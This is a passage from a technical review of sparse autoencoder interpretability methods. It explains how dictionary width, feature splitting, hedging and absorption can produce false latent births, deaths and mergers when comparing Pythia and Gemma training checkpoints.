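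The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents relative to the one with 768, or 43% of its total. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's (2.22 against 2.72), so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

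Reconstruction latents need to replace existing latents. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries when their cosine similarity exceeded the cutoff, then swapped each connected group as a unit. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. They moved in small steps from the dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by alternating between adding novel latents and swapping groups.

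Both kinds of latent could look like births in a checkpoint study. The earlier dictionary might have missed a novel latent's feature entirely, or represented a reconstruction latent's information more coarsely. Between dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 reduced this to 57%, even though the model was the same. One-to-one matching would reduce it further, to at most 50%, because the smaller dictionary has only half as many latents.

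### Latents that combine other latents

Some reconstruction latents each closely resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement, although the nine latents carry no more information than the six.

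To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and expressed each of the 49,152 directions in a wide dictionary as a sum of about four meta-latents. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

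Two tests support these decompositions. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the closest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of each wide latent may not be a combination of meta-latents.

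Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible latents, and they recommend choosing the width to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two models and does not include very wide dictionaries. In a checkpoint study, a latent for Einstein that appears at a late checkpoint might therefore be a new combination of directions the model already had.

### What a split does to matching

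In the idealised split that Suvorikova and colleagues consider, each child latent fires exactly as strongly as its parent on its own share of the parent's tokens. If the parent has activation $z(s)$ on token $s$ and child $i$ covers the set $A_i$, the product of their activations is $z(s)^2$ on $A_i$ and zero elsewhere. Their activation similarity is therefore

$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}} = \frac{\sum_{s \in A_i} z(s)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_s z(s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s \in A_i} z(s)^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{s \in A_i} z(s)^2}{\sum_s z(s)^2}} .$$

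The fraction under the last root is the child's share of the parent's energy, meaning its total squared activation. With $n$ equal shares, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{n}$, and one-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.5 gives these labels:

| Number of children | Activation similarity | Parent at the earlier checkpoint | Parent at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 stable, 1 birth | 1 stable, 1 death |
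| 4 | 0.50 | 1 stable, 3 births | 1 stable, 3 deaths |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1 death, 5 births | 5 deaths, 1 birth |

A few splits can greatly change the totals. If 100 latents in a dictionary of 1,000 each split into five and the rest stay the same, the new dictionary has 1,400 latents. One-to-one matching would count 100 deaths and 500 births, so 36% of the later dictionary would appear to be new.

A child can be the parent's partner only if its share of the energy is at least the square of the threshold, which is 25% at a threshold of 0.5, 49% at 0.7 and 64% at 0.8. An uneven split is therefore less likely than an even one to produce a false death. If one child has 40% of the energy and six others have 10% each, the parent counts as stable at a threshold of 0.5, and the six smaller children count as births.

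The choice between the two activation measures can also change the result when a match is close to the threshold. If the parent fires with constant strength on 1% of tokens and splits into four equal parts, its Pearson correlation with each child is 0.498, just below the 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues require. Their rule would therefore record one death and four births, whereas the uncentred measure would give one stable latent and three births.

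If the children also keep the parent's direction, each child's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with the parent's. A matching rule that allows several partners would then correctly identify the children as parts of the parent, but it would still mislabel the result as a split in the model.

In real dictionaries, a child latent's direction probably differs somewhat from its parent's. When Leask and colleagues compared their dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, decoder cosine and activation similarity agreed closely for pairs with a cosine above 0.5 (the coefficient of determination was 0.87). If exact copies of the parent's direction were common, many pairs would have a cosine near 1 but a much lower activation similarity. A child's direction may include a component specific to that child. For example, if a latent for base64 digits combines a general base64 direction with an equally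 strong, perpendicular direction for digits, its cosine with the general latent is 0.71.

The last column of the table shows how the same calculation produces a false merger. Suppose the earlier dictionary has five latents for base64 and the later one has a single latent, all with the same decoder direction. Matching several latents to one by decoder cosine would suggest that the model had consolidated five specific features into a general one. One-to-one matching by activation similarity would suggest that all five had disappeared and an unrelated feature had formed. Neither change took place. These errors can occur even when the two dictionaries have the same total width, because one may use its spare latents on base64 and the other on chemistry.

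Combined latents can produce splits and mergers at the same time. In the example of colours and shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally common and objects appear in only a small share of the text. The latent for blue then has an activation similarity of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with the latent for blue squares. One-to-one matching at 0.5 would give six stable latents and three births, although none of the original six latents exists in the larger dictionary. With five colours and five shapes, the similarity falls to 0.45, below the threshold, and the same matching would give ten deaths and 25 births. If the directions for colours and shapes are perpendicular and equally strong, the decoder cosine is 0.71 in both cases. Matching at a cosine threshold of 0.7 with no limit on partners would then show every colour and shape splitting and every combination arising from a merger. A researcher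 could take this as evidence that the model had learned to bind colours to shapes.

Bricken and colleagues used a measure that handles simple splits better. They calculated the cosine between two latents' activations on only the tokens where the first latent fired, repeated this for the second latent, and kept the higher value. In the idealised split, this masked similarity is always 1 because the parent and child fire identically on the child's tokens. However, a high score shows only that two latents overlap, not that they have a common origin. For example, a latent that fires with constant strength on almost every token would score highly with any narrow latent of fairly constant strength.

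### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrow dictionary avoids some splitting but mixes correlated features together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that this happens when a dictionary has fewer latents than the data has features. If an SAE has only one latent for two correlated features, that latent represents one feature plus part of the other, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. Ideally, the latent would represent only one of them.

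The simplest experiments used an SAE with one latent and two features with perpendicular directions. When the features fired independently, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature fired only alongside the first, the latent also included a positive component of the second feature's direction. When the features tended not to fire together, that component was negative. A stronger L1 penalty prevented this mixing, called hedging, for some positively correlated features, but not when the second feature fired only with the first or when the features were negatively correlated.

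We can calculate the mixture for one of their examples. Feature $f_1$ fires alone on 30% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on another 10%, and both have strength 1. The SAE has no offsets, and its encoder and decoder use the same unit direction $\ell$. Without a sparsity penalty, it minimises the squared error by choosing the $\ell$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell \cdot x)^2\big] = \ell^{\top} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \ell .$$

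The solution is the matrix's leading eigenvector, which is proportional to $f_1 + 0.30 f_2$. The latent is close to $f_1$, with a cosine of 0.96, but it also has a component along $f_2$.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training it and an unmodified copy on the same data. The original latents' decoder directions changed along those of the new latents by more than random directions would explain, which suggests that the original latents had included some of the features that the new ones represent. The effect was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested on Gemma 2 2B.

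Adding even one latent can alter an existing one. Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to CSS style sheets in HTML. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which such links often use. Changing the width can therefore alter latents that appear stable, as well as create apparent births and deaths.

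No width avoids both errors. Narrow dictionaries show more hedging, while wide ones show more splitting and, as Chanin and colleagues note, more absorption. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which compares models for medical image segmentation, found a similar trade-off with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. The smallest dictionary produced broad, mixed latents, and the largest had more splitting and many more dead latents. The study chose 16 as the best compromise, though a dictionary of that size still has some of both errors.

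### Equal width at every checkpoint

The obvious precaution is to use the same width at every checkpoint. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defends this approach for comparisons between networks, arguing that a different dictionary size shifts all feature counts systematically, so comparisons made with identical settings remain meaningful. The supporting experiment used networks with 64 hidden neurons that solved artificial logic problems. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off with adequate L1 penalties but kept rising with a very weak one, a rise the paper attributes to feature splitting.

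This is a reasonable argument for comparing total counts if the networks respond similarly to a change in settings. Matching requires more because it compares individual latents, which the seed experiments showed can differ even at equal width. Equal width also fixes only the dictionary's capacity, while the number, frequency and strength of the model's features can change during training. A width that leaves spare latents at one checkpoint may therefore be too narrow at another.

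Suppose each dictionary has six latents. At the early checkpoint, the model represents only numerals, commas and month names. The dictionary uses one latent for numerals and one for commas, and splits the month names among the other four, three months to each. By the later checkpoint, the model has also learned features for question words, chemical names and legal citations. The later dictionary uses one latent for each of these, which leaves only one for all the month names. The model has lost no features, but one-to-one matching by activation similarity, with a threshold of 0.5, reports three deaths as well as the three real births. If latents can share a partner, the four month latents appear to merge.

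The same-checkpoint control might not reveal this error. Two seeds at the early checkpoint could divide the months into the same four groups, and two seeds at the later checkpoint could each use a single latent for all the months. The seeds would then agree perfectly at each checkpoint, but the comparison between checkpoints would contain three false deaths.

Hedging can cause a similar problem when a feature becomes stronger. In the single-latent example above, suppose that $f_1$ stays the same throughout training while $f_2$ grows from strength 0 to strength 3. At the start, the latent points along $f_1$. When $f_2$ reaches strength 1, the latent's cosine with $f_1$ is 0.96, as calculated above. At strength 3 it is only 0.42, and the latent mostly represents $f_2$. Matching by decoder cosine at a threshold of 0.5 would count $f_1$ as having died, although the model represents it exactly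 as before. Matching by activation similarity would still count the latent as stable, with a similarity of 0.68. Neither result correctly describes the change in the model, which is that $f_2$ became stronger.

These examples show only what could happen in real checkpoints. There is direct evidence, however, that dictionaries of equal width can differ in their number of active latents. Stecher and colleagues gave every Pythia-160M dictionary 49,152 latents. At layer 8, the number that met their activity threshold fell from 954 at step 10,000 to 673 at the end of training. At layer 11, it fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. These figures leave out most of the dictionary because the threshold excludes rare latents.

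The effective rank of the layer 5 activations also fell, from 220 at step 10,000 to 55 at the end of training, while the number of active latents fell only from 963 to 790. The dictionary therefore went from about four active latents per effective dimension to about 14. It may have divided the activations more finely late in training, or the activations may have contained more features in fewer dimensions. The ratio can't distinguish these explanations, because effective rank measures how variance is spread across directions and does not count features.

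The shape of the activations also does not change steadily in one direction. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that activations in Pythia and OLMo 2 go through three phases: they first collapse onto a few dominant directions, then expand into more, and later become concentrated again. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) likewise finds that a measure of dimension in Pythia-1.4B drops sharply, recovers and then falls late in training. If a dictionary of fixed width is relatively small for the activations during expansion and relatively large during compression, the false labels could change from mergers to splits within a single training run. This is an inference, since neither study trained dictionaries of several widths to test it.

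Researchers can test for these effects by training dictionaries of several widths at each checkpoint. If one early latent seems to split into three by a later checkpoint, a wider dictionary at the early checkpoint may already contain the same three latents. In that case, the model probably made the distinction before the apparent split. A late latent is more likely to represent a feature that is new to the model if it has no match in any of the early dictionaries. But a wider dictionary makes accidental matches more likely, so researchers need to estimate how often unrelated latents exceed the matching threshold at each width.

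## The first-letter experiment, in which general latents stop firing

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases feature absorption, in which specific latents fire in place of a general latent on some of its inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this error in *A is for Absorption* and measured it on the task of naming a word's first letter, where the correct answer is indisputable.

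### The task and an example

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed several words with their first letters, then a final word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual stream at the final word, which was always a single token. For ground truth, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activation vector whether the word begins with a given letter. If a probe succeeds on words it was not trained on, the activations encode the first letter in an easily readable form, regardless of how an SAE decomposes them.

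For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's in each of Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE's latents classified words as well as the probes. The letter latents in sparser SAEs were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in denser SAEs caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

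One SAE at layer 3 shows why latents miss words. Latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S" and fires on most such words, but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

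To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent's activation to zero and measured the change in the margin between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Once they deleted the component of latent 1085 that lay along the probe direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore still using the first letter of "short", even though the latent that seemed to represent that letter did not fire.

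### Measuring the absorption rate

Feature splitting can also keep a letter's latent from firing, without any absorption. In one SAE, "starts with L" had separate latents for lower and upper case. To account for splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on a few latents at a time. If adding a latent raised the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they counted that latent among the letter's main latents.

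They then looked for words that the full probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1 larger than the next largest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

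Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and SAEs trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose with width and sparsity but showed no clear pattern across layers. The most affected letters varied widely from one SAE to another. Two checkpoints' dictionaries of equal width can therefore differ in absorption if one has fewer active latents per token or has absorbed different words.

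*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also shows the effect of width, by comparing dictionaries trained on a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents has a general latent for female words. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fires on some uses of "Lily" and "Sue", which have latents of their own. Matryoshka dictionaries reduce this problem by requiring their first latents to reconstruct the input without the more specific ones.

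The measured rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where a main latent still fires weakly or where several latents absorb the letter together. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter to the position where it will produce the answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. This works at every layer, allows several absorbing latents and gives partial scores. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar fractional score and a strict one, which requires that no main latent fires and that a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the letter's projection. Absorption rates from these tests are not directly comparable.

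Measuring contributions along the probe direction has another advantage when comparing checkpoints. An early checkpoint may be unable to complete the spelling prompt even if a probe can already read the letter from its activations. Removing a latent would then have little effect on the answer, so the original test would detect little absorption even if the letter latents had many gaps. The projection method needs only a new probe at each checkpoint. If the probe stays accurate while a latent stops firing on many of its words, the model has probably kept the feature and the dictionary has divided it differently.

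### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can lower an SAE's loss when one feature occurs only alongside another. Let the parent $f_1$ be "starts with S" and the child $f_2$ be "short". Their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the two occur together with probability $p_{11}$, and the child never occurs alone.

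The proof considers a family of SAEs with two latents, no offsets and a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad w_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1 .$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent represents one feature. At $\delta = 1$, the child latent represents both features and the parent latent is silent whenever the child is present. The activations for each input are:

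| Input | Probability | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $p_{10}$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | $p_{11}$ | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ |
| Neither | $1 - p_{10} - p_{11}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity term changes. The expected total activation is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta),$$

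which falls by $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Any positive penalty therefore favours full absorption within this family, however small the penalty is.

In the proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises, but many SAEs fix its length at one. With that constraint, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to give the same reconstruction. The total activation on inputs with both features then falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so full absorption still has the lowest loss.

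*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a particular family of weights. In a dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, no latent can fire only on inputs where another also fires, unless their directions are identical. A latent for labradors and a latent for all dogs therefore can't coexist in an optimal dictionary. Absorption turns the dog latent into one for dogs other than labradors, so the two no longer fire together. A check of about 14 million pairs of latents from a GPT-2 SAE found no violations of this condition on the kind of text used to train the SAE.

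However, training does not always find the best dictionary, so a proof about the optimal dictionary need not describe a trained one. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, including parent and child pairs. With only two features, the exact optimum has one latent for the parent and another for the sum of parent and child. None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment learned such a combined latent, and neither did any of 3,300 others trained with a faster method. But these SAEs barely found the individual features either. In the main experiment, the median cosine between a feature and its closest latent ranged from about 0.47 to 0.73 across settings. These results are therefore weak evidence about absorption in dictionaries that do find features, such as those in the first-letter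 experiment.

### Partial absorption

Chanin and colleagues also tested absorption directly by training SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features. The SAEs recovered all four features when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAEs learned the $\delta = 1$ pattern for that pair and still recovered the other two.

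Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied slightly around 1:

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

When the child feature is present, its latent adds a nearly fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78. The parent latent adds only the remainder, so it stops firing if the parent's strength drops below that amount. If the parent latent was firing weakly, a one-quarter drop in the parent's strength is enough to stop it. If the parent feature weakened this much between two checkpoints, a researcher applying one fixed dictionary to both would see the parent latent stop firing on every input that contained the child.

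Absorption can occur even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another experiment, where 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. During training, a model may learn a specific feature before it reliably represents the general one on the same words. As it learns the general feature on more of those words, the two would occur together more often and absorption could increase. The general latent would then weaken on the words where the model had just learned the general feature. This is an inference from the toy model, and no checkpoint experiment here tests it.

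Absorption also appeared in an SAE with a top-k limit applied to each batch and no L1 penalty. When one latent represents two features, another latent can fire within the limit, which improves the reconstruction. Absorption can therefore also occur in the top-k SAEs that Stecher and colleagues trained on Pythia checkpoints.

### How absorption affects a match

The following calculations are idealised. They assume that absorption silences the parent latent completely on some tokens and leaves it unchanged on the rest.

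An absorbed parent latent fires exactly as the intact version does but on fewer tokens, like one child in an idealised split. If it loses a share $\varphi$ of its energy, the activation similarity between the two versions is therefore $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$, and at a threshold of 0.5 the parent latent counts as stable until $\varphi$ exceeds 0.75. In the toy model with constant strengths, the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so $\varphi$ is 0.2 and the similarity is 0.89. A stricter threshold would detect absorption sooner but count it as a death. At a threshold of 0.8, the parent latent would count as dead after losing just over 36% of its energy.

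A general latent can lose energy to many specific latents. If the latents for ten common words beginning with S each absorb 8% of the general latent's energy, $\varphi$ reaches 0.8 and the similarity falls to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the general latent would count as dead, even though the model represents the first letter of every word as before.

The result can also depend on which checkpoints a researcher compares. Suppose $\varphi$ is 0 at the first checkpoint, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third, and the earlier gaps remain as new ones appear. The similarity is 0.71 between the first two checkpoints and 0.63 between the last two, so matching successive checkpoints gives one unbroken lineage. Comparing the first checkpoint directly with the third gives 0.45, so the latent appears to have died.

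So far, only one of the two latents has had gaps, but in practice both dictionaries will probably absorb some words, and not necessarily the same ones. If each parent latent loses a share $\varphi$ of the original energy and the losses are independent, the similarity is $1-\varphi$. If the two sets of absorbed words don't overlap, it is $(1-2\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$.

| Energy absorbed | One latent has gaps | Both have independent gaps | Both have gaps on different words |
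|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 35% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |

When the two latents have gaps on entirely different words, a loss of just over a third in each is enough to bring their similarity below 0.5. The 75% figure therefore overstates the loss needed in most real comparisons. A same-checkpoint control would reveal this mismatch if different seeds absorb different words, but it would miss absorption that occurs in every seed at one checkpoint and not at the other.

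Absorption has the opposite effect on decoder cosine. In the proof, the parent latent keeps its direction, so its decoder cosine with the intact version is 1 however much it absorbs. The child latent changes from $f_2$ to $f_1 + f_2$. Its cosine with the original is

$$\frac{(f_1+f_2)\cdot f_2}{\|f_1+f_2\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71 .$$

This just passes a threshold of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the absorbing latent would count as a birth and the pure child latent as a death, even though the two fire on the same tokens in the same proportions and so have an activation similarity of 1.

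In this example, activation similarity suggests that the parent changed and the child did not, while decoder cosine suggests the reverse. A study that records both measures could use this disagreement to find possible cases of absorption. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a related sign within a single dictionary, encoder-decoder asymmetry, but caution that it could have other causes.

The false birth is probably less common than the false narrowing. The figure of 0.71 comes from assuming that the absorbing latent contains equal amounts of parent and child, but latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe. Removing that component would leave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the original. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so decoder matching would usually treat them as unchanged. Suvorikova and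 colleagues use a similar idealised model of absorption for a method that can match the parent to both its narrowed version and the absorbing latent.

### HiPACE and a critical sparsity penalty

In the $\delta$ proof, any positive penalty favours absorption, so there is no critical penalty. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a critical penalty for a different phenomenon that it also calls absorption. In that phenomenon, a general latent takes over from specific ones, as when a latent for fruit replaces latents for apples, bananas and pears. This is the reverse of the first-letter experiment, where specific latents take over from a general one.

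Their model has a parent direction $v$ and a family of $K$ children with directions $v + \alpha r_i$. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ are all perpendicular and have length one, so $\alpha$ measures how distinct the children are. If $k$ children are active at once, the activation vector is

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of active children. The SAE pays a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, however strongly it fires.

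Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of representing $x$. Using one latent per child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs $\lambda k$. Using only a parent latent costs $\lambda$, but it loses the differences between the children, which adds a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is at least as cheap when

$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

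A penalty above $\lambda_c$ therefore favours the general latent, and a lower one favours the specific latents. The threshold $\lambda_c$ is $2\alpha^2$ with two active children and approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children grows.

The formula requires at least two active children. With only one, the child latent and the parent latent both incur a penalty of $\lambda$, but only the child latent reconstructs the input perfectly, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the parent better. This seriously limits the formula's use for language, where a token usually names one fruit or begins with one letter. The comparison also omits a third option, a separate latent for every combination of active children. Such a latent reconstructs $x$ perfectly with a penalty of $\lambda$, which is better than both alternatives. Covering every pair of ten children would take 45 of these latents, so the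 boundary is more relevant to dictionaries too small to hold them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$. The observed transition was always within 15% of the predicted one, but they compared the two options by direct calculation, without training SAEs. When they trained top-k SAEs on 16 combinations, the transition was within one active latent of the prediction in 12. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences between children.

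The evidence from a language model is weaker. Before running their main test on Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's estimated boundary and how consistently one latent dominated its members. They found +0.41. They attribute much of this result to family size, which affects how often one latent dominates by chance. The estimated boundary also used the total number of children instead of the number active at once.

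They then developed a different measure, which compares how well decoder directions match the parent and its children, and applied it unchanged to new families. The correlations were in the predicted direction, at −0.61 for layer 6 and −0.91 for layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them. But the two layers required different ways of estimating the parent direction, and both the estimated boundary and the new measure depend on how much the children's activations differ. The result is stronger evidence for a link between that difference and the dictionary's structure than for a sharp boundary.

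### Could a gradual change look like a sudden death?

HiPACE did not test how a family of features changes over training, so applying its formula to checkpoints is inference. In principle, a small change in feature strength could carry a dictionary across the boundary. Suppose a family has ten children, two of them are active whenever the family is, and the penalty is 0.5 at every checkpoint. The boundary in $\alpha$ is then

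$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda(k-1)}{k}} = 0.5 .$$

If training raises $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6, the representation with the lower loss changes from one parent latent to ten child latents. The activation similarity between the parent and each child is $\sqrt{2/10}$, or 0.45, so one-to-one matching at a threshold of 0.5 would report one death and ten births. Yet the model still has the general direction at its original strength, and the child directions have become only somewhat more distinct.

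Growth in the overall size of the activations could have the same effect. Multiplying every activation by 1.5 multiplies the reconstruction error by 2.25 but leaves a fixed penalty per active latent unchanged. This is equivalent to raising $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the features have not changed relative to one another. Scaling each checkpoint's activations to the same average size before training the SAEs would remove this effect. Top-k SAEs avoid it because multiplying all activations by a constant does not change which $k$ latents give the best reconstruction. A change in how distinct the children are can still affect them.

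A latent can appear to die suddenly even when the dictionary changes gradually, because matching uses a threshold. If absorption gradually lowers a parent latent's similarity from 0.51 to 0.49, its label changes from stable to dead at a threshold of 0.5. Widely spaced checkpoints make this harder to recognise, since they may skip the gradual decline. Stecher and colleagues record most births and deaths in the first 7% of Pythia's training, which their schedule samples only at steps 0, 1,000 and 10,000. Feature strengths may also change quickly during this period, so these early events particularly need checking.

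One check is to train SAEs with several sparsity penalties, or several values of $k$, at both checkpoints. If a general latent is missing at the later checkpoint under one setting but present under a sparser one, the SAE's settings are a more likely cause than the model losing the feature. For features with known labels, such as first letters, a probe is a more direct test. If the probe still detects the feature accurately at the later checkpoint, the missing latent is not evidence that the model has lost the feature.

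## Separate dictionaries at seven Pythia checkpoints

Stecher and colleagues trained a separate SAE at every checkpoint they studied, and most of their conclusions depend on which latents matched. Differences between dictionaries could therefore affect almost every number they report.

### Set-up and training budget

The study used steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and trained top-k SAEs ($k = 32$) on the residual stream at four layers. The dictionaries have 49,152 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Pythia-410M. The study ran the same 20,000 tokens through every checkpoint and matched latents one to one between successive checkpoints by activation correlation, with a threshold of 0.5.

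The paper gives two different training budgets for the SAEs. The methods section describes 4,000 steps with a batch size of 64, which comes to 256,000 tokens, while an appendix gives 128,000. Both budgets are so small that, with 32 active latents per token, the average latent would have fired only 83 to 167 times during training.

Dictionaries trained on so little data may reproduce poorly across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M from three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a counterpart in both other dictionaries and unstable if it had one in neither. Of the latents in these two groups, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion. Stecher and colleagues used about 1/200 of the smaller amount, although they took more optimisation steps,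 in much smaller batches. Lim and colleagues matched latents by decoder cosine, so their percentages don't carry over directly.

### About fifty persistent latents

Stecher and colleagues call a latent a persistent carrier if its lineage is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. At step 1,000, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were already present. Pythia-160M's loss was still above 5 nats at that point, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. In the early layers, many persistent carriers fire on word endings or fragments of characters. At layer 8, several fire on words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "However".

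The share of persistent latents present by step 1,000 rises from 73% to 86% when persistence requires stability at five checkpoints, and to 100% when it requires six. The paper interprets this as support for early formation, but the 100% follows from the definition, because a latent can't be stable at all six checkpoints unless it was present at the first.

They then tested whether these latents matter to the final model by removing a whole group at once, across all four layers. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of non-persistent roots and of leaves. A root is a latent whose firing pattern covers those of at least ten others, and a leaf is one whose firing pattern covers no others. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

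| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 nats means that the geometric mean probability the model gives to the correct token falls to about 41% of its previous value. The difference between persistent latents and non-persistent roots is clear in Pythia-410M, but the intervals overlap in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, removing leaves also did more harm than removing non-persistent roots.

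In Pythia-160M, most of the effect came from 19 latents that fire on things like encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and separators. Removing only these raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which include the sentence openers, raised it by 0.001 nats.

The ablation shows that persistent latents matter, but not that their age is the reason. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which reappear across seeds contribute more to the model's predictions. Lim and colleagues found that a latent's contribution to reconstruction predicted its stability across seeds with an AUROC of 0.80. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is chance.) Persistent latents would therefore tend to have a larger effect even if persistence measured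 only how easily dictionary training recovers them.

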